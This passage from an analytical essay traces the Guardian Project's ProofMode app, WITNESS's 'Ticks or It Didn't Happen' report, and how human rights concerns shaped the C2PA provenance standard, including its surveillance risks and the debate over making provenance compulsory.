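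It also supports C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity's standard for signed provenance records, so a recipient can use any tool that reads the standard. C2PA software usually puts the signed record inside the photo or video, whereas the original ProofMode kept its data in separate files. According to the Guardian Project's *Proofmode and C2PA*, developers can have the phone create its own key and a "self-signed" certificate, which no outside authority has confirmed. This protects people who do not want to register with anyone, but it brings back Lieberbiber's objection that the phone's owner is vouching for themselves. The Guardian Project also lists a service for verifying devices and signing attestations, which can supply some outside support.

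The Guardian Project also turned ProofMode's core into a library, code that other developers can build into their own apps. Starling Lab, a research group based at Stanford, was the first to try this, using a modified copy of the encrypted messaging app Signal. According to Starling Lab's *ProofMode Authentication*, when someone took a photo in the app, it signed the photo along with its time, location and nearby mobile masts, and registered the hash through OpenTimestamps. When the user sent the photo, the app also made a tiny payment in the cryptocurrency MobileCoin, with the first 16 digits of the hash in its memo. The recipient could compare those digits with the file that arrived, and could read the metadata in the conversation without opening a separate program.

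Starling Lab gave this app to photographers in Kharkiv as part of Project Dokaz ("proof" in Ukrainian), after Russian forces shelled the city's schools. An attacker can argue that a school was a legitimate target because soldiers were using it, so the photographers regularly visited schools to record that no soldiers were there. Starling Lab says this let the team verify that the military had not taken over the buildings. A photograph shows only what was in front of the camera during a visit, so the strength of that conclusion depends on how often the photographers went and how much of each building they covered.

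ProofMode played a limited part in the project's legal work. Starling Lab's *Project Dokaz* dates the Signal work to January 2023 and states that the project's filings to the International Criminal Court and UN agencies all relied on open-source material, mainly from social media. Field photographs authenticated with the Guardian Project's help came in June 2022, a month after the first filing to the court, and corroborated it. However, a Starling Lab post (2023) lists ProofMode among the tools used for a submission to a UN special rapporteur about attacks on schools.

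In April 2025 the Guardian Project's *Empowering Mobile Journalism with CuttingRoom and C2PA* (2025) announced that the ProofMode team was helping to add C2PA records to CuttingRoom Reporter, an iPhone app for journalists. That November a group led by Evan Henshaw-Plath and backed by Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey introduced DiVine, which revives the six-second video service Vine and bans AI-generated clips. DiVine uses ProofMode's library to attach hashes, signatures and device attestation to new videos. Its team also planned badges that viewers could tap to see the proof.

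The Guardian Project's *DiVine Supports Proofmode* (2025), published on 1 December, described this feature as still in development. DiVine opened to the public on 29 April 2026 with ProofMode among its checks, according to Doolpa (2026), which summarises other outlets' reports. Deseret News (2025) reported that DiVine also runs software to spot AI-generated clips and lets users report suspicious ones. DiVine warns that a staged event can earn full verification.

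### Installs and actual use

Google Play shows only that ProofMode has passed 10,000 downloads. AppBrain's *Proofmode*, a page on a site that tracks Android apps, records that the app reached 1,000 installs within about ten weeks of its release, 5,000 in October 2018 and 10,000 only in December 2023. In May 2026 AppBrain put the total at about 14,000, with 81 downloads in the previous 30 days. AppWisp's *Proofmode* gives a total of 13,033.

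These totals are estimates and need some caution. AppGoblin's *Proofmode*, from a third tracker, gives a similar total of 13,700, but lists a loss of 5,730 installs in one week and a gain of 386 over four weeks. The Guardian Project does not appear to have published its own count, so Google's "10,000+" is the closest to a first-hand figure. Even so, ProofMode clearly remained a niche tool on Google Play. ObscuraCam has passed 100,000 downloads there, and Orbot, the Guardian Project's app for using Tor, has passed 10 million on Android, according to Digital Rights Community.

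The Google Play figure leaves out iPhone users, people who got the app from GitHub or the Guardian Project's own repository, and people who use ProofMode's code inside other apps. DiVine could make that last group much larger than the ProofMode app's own user base.

Installing the app did not guarantee that it worked. In reviews that AppBrain reproduces, the owner of a Galaxy S9+ reported in 2019 that ProofMode kept showing a message that no proof existed yet. In 2022, the owner of an S20 Ultra wrote that it had failed to produce a single proof in months of trying. A handful of reviews is too few to establish how common such failures were. But the failures are especially harmful in an app designed for people to install and forget, because the user may not discover the problem until a lawyer asks for the proof.

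## How the apps shaped Gregory's and WITNESS's positions on provenance standards

In 2014 Gregory wanted phone makers and platforms to build proof modes into everyday products. By 2019 large companies were taking up the idea. Adobe, Twitter and *The New York Times* had launched the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) to create a common way to record the history of photos and videos, and start-ups hoped to put verified capture into phones' chips and operating systems. In December 2019 WITNESS published *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* ("ticks" are checkmarks), a report in which Gregory and the researcher Gabi Ivens asked what would happen to people who film abuses if everyone came to expect such proof.

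Gregory and WITNESS still thought that verified capture could supply valuable evidence, and they kept Gregory's old condition that people should choose whether to use it. But they now worried that this choice could become meaningless. WITNESS admitted that in 2013 it had not predicted how far people would use social media as a weapon, or how often they would dismiss real reports as "fake news". Both trends had created demand for authentication well beyond human rights work.

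The report borrows David Collingridge's 1980 observation that a technology's effects are hard to predict until many people use it, and by then it is hard to change. Ivens and Gregory wanted to find the harms while companies could still avoid them. They set out 14 dilemmas, drawing on 21 interviews and a review of seven tools. These were ProofMode, Tella, eyeWitness to Atrocities and four newer products (Truepic, Serelay, Amber and eWitness). Much of the evidence comes from people who build or study such tools, so the report is better at identifying possible harms than at showing how common they are.

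### The ratchet effect

The developers told Ivens and Gregory that they did not want people to distrust every video that lacked their signature. But developers do not control what judges, editors and viewers come to expect. The report calls the danger a "ratchet effect", in which each new technology that spreads raises the standard of proof for people who cannot use it or cannot use it safely.

Amber worked mainly with American police forces, building its system into officers' body cameras. An officer and a demonstrator could film the same arrest, and only the officer's video would come with cryptographic proof. Lawyers were already citing missing metadata to challenge evidence. In a dispute between the actor Johnny Depp and his former wife, Depp's lawyer objected that photographs said to show damage from a fight contained "no metadata". Platforms could also put unauthenticated videos at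 a disadvantage, without banning them, by ranking authenticated ones higher in search results and news feeds.

The same report shows why some activists want these tools. Muhammad Najem, a 15-year-old in Syria's Idlib province, had been accused on Twitter of lying about his location. He started filming with Truepic, which gave each video a page showing when and where he recorded it, and Al Jazeera used his footage. A rule that kept verified capture away from vulnerable people would have hurt him. WITNESS therefore asked for a system that people can opt into or out of "without prejudice", which is much harder to guarantee than an off switch.

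### Surveillance and custody of the data

Ivens and Gregory compare the surveillance risk to that of colour laser printers, many of which mark every page with tiny yellow dots that identify the machine. They count these dots among the clues that led to the arrest of Reality Winner, who leaked an American intelligence document in 2017. A signed video could lead the police to its maker in the same way. Human rights advocates in Yemen were so afraid of this that they turned off Tella's metadata completely.

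Hany Farid, an expert in detecting altered images, compared secure recording to a camera flash, which the user can turn on or off. WITNESS answered that anyone can see whether a flash has fired. It is much harder to tell what a capture app is recording. Someone who leaves the app off by mistake loses the evidence, and someone who leaves it on by mistake may publish the location of their home. Truepic let users share an exact location, only the city, or nothing, and kept pictures private by default. These settings help, but details that are harmless separately can still identify a person when combined.

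Many of these tools also require trust in whoever stores the data. Izitru, an early service for authenticating images, lost users, and in 2016 the American military research agency DARPA licensed its code and data. Izitru gave its customers two months' notice to delete their pictures, but an activist who missed the message would have had no say in what happened to theirs. A court can also order a company to hand over material. An app like ProofMode avoids those risks by keeping files on the phone, but the user loses them if the police destroy it.

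Even sealed equipment can be hacked. In 2018 the security researcher Josh Mitchell tested police body cameras, which Lieberbiber had held up as a model of reliable recording. Mitchell tested five models from five companies and found that attackers could break into many of them remotely and, in some cases, alter the footage without leaving a trace.

### Old phones and rooted phones

Developers want to sign a picture as close to the sensor as possible, because an attacker could insert a fake anywhere between the sensor and the signing software. The safest place to sign is therefore inside the phone's hardware, so people have to buy a new phone to get this protection. Serelay tried to avoid this by supporting cheap phones and versions of Android several years old, but software on an old phone cannot offer the same protection.

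Rooted phones present a similar choice. The game Pokémon GO refused to run on them because cheaters were faking their GPS positions, but this also shut out people who had rooted their phones for other reasons. Truepic and Serelay let owners of rooted phones keep recording but attached a warning, and ProofMode noted the phone's condition in its data. That seems the better approach, provided that the person reading the warning knows why activists root their phones.

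### Why a tick cannot settle the matter

After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, a picture of a flooded McDonald's spread online. The picture was real, but it came from a 2009 art installation. A verification system would have given it a tick, and the tick would probably have made the false caption more convincing. In its verification work, WITNESS found that the most common kind of false content was genuine footage with a misleading description.

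Platforms already knew that people misread verification ticks. In 2017 Twitter gave one to Jason Kessler, the white supremacist who organised the Charlottesville rally, and many people took it as an endorsement. YouTube found that nearly a third of its users misread its own badge the same way. Warnings can mislead too. In 2017 researchers at Dartmouth found that a general warning about false news made people less likely to believe true headlines.

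Ivens and Gregory concluded that verified capture should be "a signal rather than the signal" of trust. In practice, an editor should ask who filmed a video and whether other recordings match it, even if the video is signed, and should not reject a video just because it is unsigned. WITNESS gave developers a principle that depends mostly on how other people behave. Software can encourage that behaviour only a little, for example by showing what it checked instead of just a tick.

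### From ProofMode to an industry standard

In his 2024 thesis, Gregory describes how the reputation of metadata changed. After Snowden's revelations, people saw it mainly as a threat. WITNESS and the Guardian Project then promoted "metadata for good" through tools such as ProofMode. By the time of *Ticks*, fear of disinformation had made metadata seem normal again. The stages overlapped more than this account suggests, since Gregory was already using the phrase "metadata for good" in 2014. Although metadata's reputation changed, a location record was as dangerous at a checkpoint in 2019 as in 2013.

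Gregory's thesis describes ProofMode as a reference design for "authenticity infrastructure", the term he and WITNESS use for systems that track provenance across devices, software and platforms. It also claims that *Ticks* "heavily influenced" two industry projects, the CAI and C2PA. Gregory writes that the report reached senior people at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, and that its findings were presented at the CAI's launch conference.

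The first test is the CAI's founding white paper of August 2020. Gregory points to its principles on privacy, global use, cost and misuse. The misuse principle calls for reviews of how the system might threaten human rights or put vulnerable groups at risk. The paper also names human rights activists as one of three main kinds of user, and says they particularly need anonymity and ways to remove information. *Ticks* raised similar concerns. But WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020) states that WITNESS was a co-author, and Gregory's thesis lists him as a contributor. The principles therefore show that WITNESS used its role in writing the paper to advance its concerns, not that its report persuaded outsiders.

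WITNESS had less effect on the project's purpose. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Setting the Standard for Digital Content Attribution* describes the initiative's first mission as an industry standard for attribution, meaning credit for whoever made something. In *CAI Achieves Milestone*, the CAI's director, Parsons, said that creators could "securely attach their identity" to their work. This suits a professional photographer who wants credit but gives someone filming soldiers a reason to avoid it.

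C2PA brought the CAI's work together with Project Origin, a similar effort by Microsoft and the BBC. Gregory co-chaired C2PA's Threats and Harms Taskforce, which assessed how the standard might hurt people. C2PA says in its harms assessment that the taskforce based its judgements partly on WITNESS's work and consultations around the world. In *Ticks*, Ivens and Gregory had described a Tanzanian law that made popular bloggers register with the government and pay about two million shillings. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* similarly warns about "fake news" laws that force journalists to register, and about governments using stores of provenance records to track content. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* warns that buyers may pay less for work by people who lack the tools or avoid them for privacy.

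So the claim of influence on C2PA is supported, at least for its analysis of harms. Gregory also writes that the taskforce's findings confirmed those of *Ticks*. But he co-chaired the taskforce, and it started from the dilemmas in his report, so its findings provide little independent confirmation.

ProofMode's technical influence is harder to find. C2PA uses certificates, in which an authority vouches for a signer's key, and did not adopt ProofMode's OpenPGP signatures or separate proof files. The standard later influenced the app, when the Guardian Project added C2PA to ProofMode. The apps seem to have mattered more for the experience WITNESS gained from them than for their code.

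*Human Rights In Standards*, by WITNESS's Jacobo Castellanos Rivadeneira (2025), draws lessons from working inside C2PA, a coalition made up mainly of technology and news companies. Its lessons include using guidance documents alongside the technical rules and setting up oversight that continues after a standard is published. Both are sensible, but they also show the limits of what WITNESS had achieved, because a company can follow C2PA's technical specification and ignore its guidance about harm.

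### How it was made, not who made it

In testimony to the US Senate in 2023, Gregory argued that a provenance record should show viewers how someone made a piece of media, including any use of AI, without having to reveal who made it. A viewer does not need the photographer's name to know whether a picture of an explosion came from a camera or an image generator.

Under C2PA's guiding principles, the standard should not include judgments about whether a given record is good, and producers should be able to record whatever information "they wish to disclose", so they could leave out their names. But a record with no name still needs a signature, and signatures can link one picture to another, as ProofMode's did in 2017.

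*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) reports that Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, addresses this part of the problem by using a new certificate for every image. Someone with a hundred photos from the same phone cannot match them by their certificates. Paquin also considers a photographer who documents abuses for a news agency and wants to prove the affiliation without giving a name. The agency may prefer not to know which photographer signed a picture, so that no government can force it to identify them. Cryptographic methods can provide different degrees of this anonymity.

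The Pixel brought part of Gregory's 2014 proposal to an ordinary phone. Its owners do not have to find and install a human rights app, or explain to the police why they have one. The first consumer camera with C2PA built in, Leica's M11-P, had gone on sale in October 2023, but few people at demonstrations carry a Leica. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) reports that Pixel cameras meet C2PA's Assurance Level 2, a grade for how securely a product signs its records.

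*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file still remove the provenance record. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), C2PA's rules guarantee only that checking software can detect tampering with the credentials themselves and with certain parts of the file. The software ignores changes in an "exclusion range", so a valid result does not mean that every part of the file is intact. This matters to a lawyer relying on a location stored in the file but outside the credentials.

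### The 2026 surveillance report

On 8 July 2026 WITNESS launched the report *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* in Geneva. Content Credentials is the public name for records made to the C2PA standard. Castellanos was the lead author, and about thirty experts reviewed the text. In its account of the event, WITNESS (2026) writes that harm could arise if governments misuse regulation, someone exploits the system's architecture, or companies implement it badly. The report explores these risks through seven fictional scenarios.

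One of them, which Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes at length, concerns a documentary filmmaker. Her foreign distributors require software that supports C2PA. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country, as she would for any program. By default, the software attaches these details to every file she exports, using an extension to C2PA for recording identity. She could turn this off in an advanced menu she has never opened. Months later, she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and sends the clip to a press freedom group, meaning to stay anonymous, but the file contains her name.

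Nobody in this story breaks the standard or means to expose her. C2PA is officially optional, but her distributors required it for doing business with her, and the software maker chose the default. CameraV's unencrypted default was an earlier, milder version of the same mistake.

A second scenario is harder to prevent. A human rights organisation sends footage of possible war crimes to a monitoring body and takes great care to protect the fieldworker who filmed it. The footage's provenance record does not name the organisation, but it does identify the software. In safer countries, the organisation publishes videos made with the same software under its own name. A hostile government that already knows the organisation works in the area searches an index of public C2PA records and finds the match. Because very few people there use the software, the match points to the organisation.

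The Pixel's fresh certificates would not solve this, because the clue is the software's name, not the key. Using popular software would help, as would leaving its name out of the record. This is also an argument for Gregory's old idea of building such features into ordinary phones, since a record that millions of devices could have made reveals much less.

In one of the other scenarios, a government passes an "anti-disinformation" law and uses the records the law requires to trace a reporter. In another, a local newsroom hides its role in an investigation behind a foreign partner, but the provenance data reveals that role. An anonymous video maker is also identified. Phillips (2026), in *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights*, mentions someone refused work verifying content because a government dislikes their politics.

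Viewers may be at risk too. Some checking software contacts an outside server, which can then log the viewer's network address, rough location, the time and the item they checked. The report says C2PA's specifications require neither consent nor disclosure for this. In a country where watching a banned video is dangerous, checking whether it is real could put a viewer at more risk than watching it without checking.

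These stories show that such harms are possible with the current design, but not that any government has yet carried out such a search. WITNESS still supports provenance, which the report calls "increasingly necessary". According to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, Castellanos said at the launch that the technology should do "two things at once": authenticate content and protect the people who make it.

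### Should provenance be compulsory?

C2PA's supporters have a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. C2PA's *Implementation Guidance* describes the system as opt-in, and the standard does not require a signer to publish a name. Paquin notes that it also allows statements to be removed from a record. Better defaults would have protected the filmmaker without a change to the standard.

But WITNESS points out that a government could make journalists register their identities before their work could carry valid credentials, without any change to C2PA's specifications. The technical system could not distinguish that order from a news agency's legitimate decision to sign its own pictures.

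Since August 2026, transparency rules under the European Union's AI Act have required AI companies to mark what their systems generate. WITNESS belonged to a working group on the code of practice for these rules. In its January 2026 comments, WITNESS (2026) asked the drafters to limit user-related data to what was strictly necessary, protect it, and avoid exposing it widely or storing it centrally. This fits Gregory's 2023 position that the law can require a record of how something was made without requiring the maker's identity.

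Marking AI content will not be enough if people who make deceptive videos use software that adds no mark, or remove the mark. There is therefore a serious case for also requiring provenance for camera footage. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, whom WITNESS quotes in *Ticks*, argued that authentication would have limited use until the main platforms checked for it and required it for posting.

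Their argument is strong because viewers can infer little from a missing record when records are optional. If one genuine video in a hundred has credentials, a video without them is hardly more suspicious than before. If 99 in a hundred have them, a missing record becomes a good reason for doubt, and platforms can use it to catch fakes. But the one genuine video without them may come from someone with an old phone, or someone who turned the feature off because police were searching people nearby. A missing record counts more against that person as it becomes more useful for catching fakes. WITNESS's demand that people be able to opt out "without prejudice" therefore means giving up some of the power to detect fakes that a compulsory system would provide.
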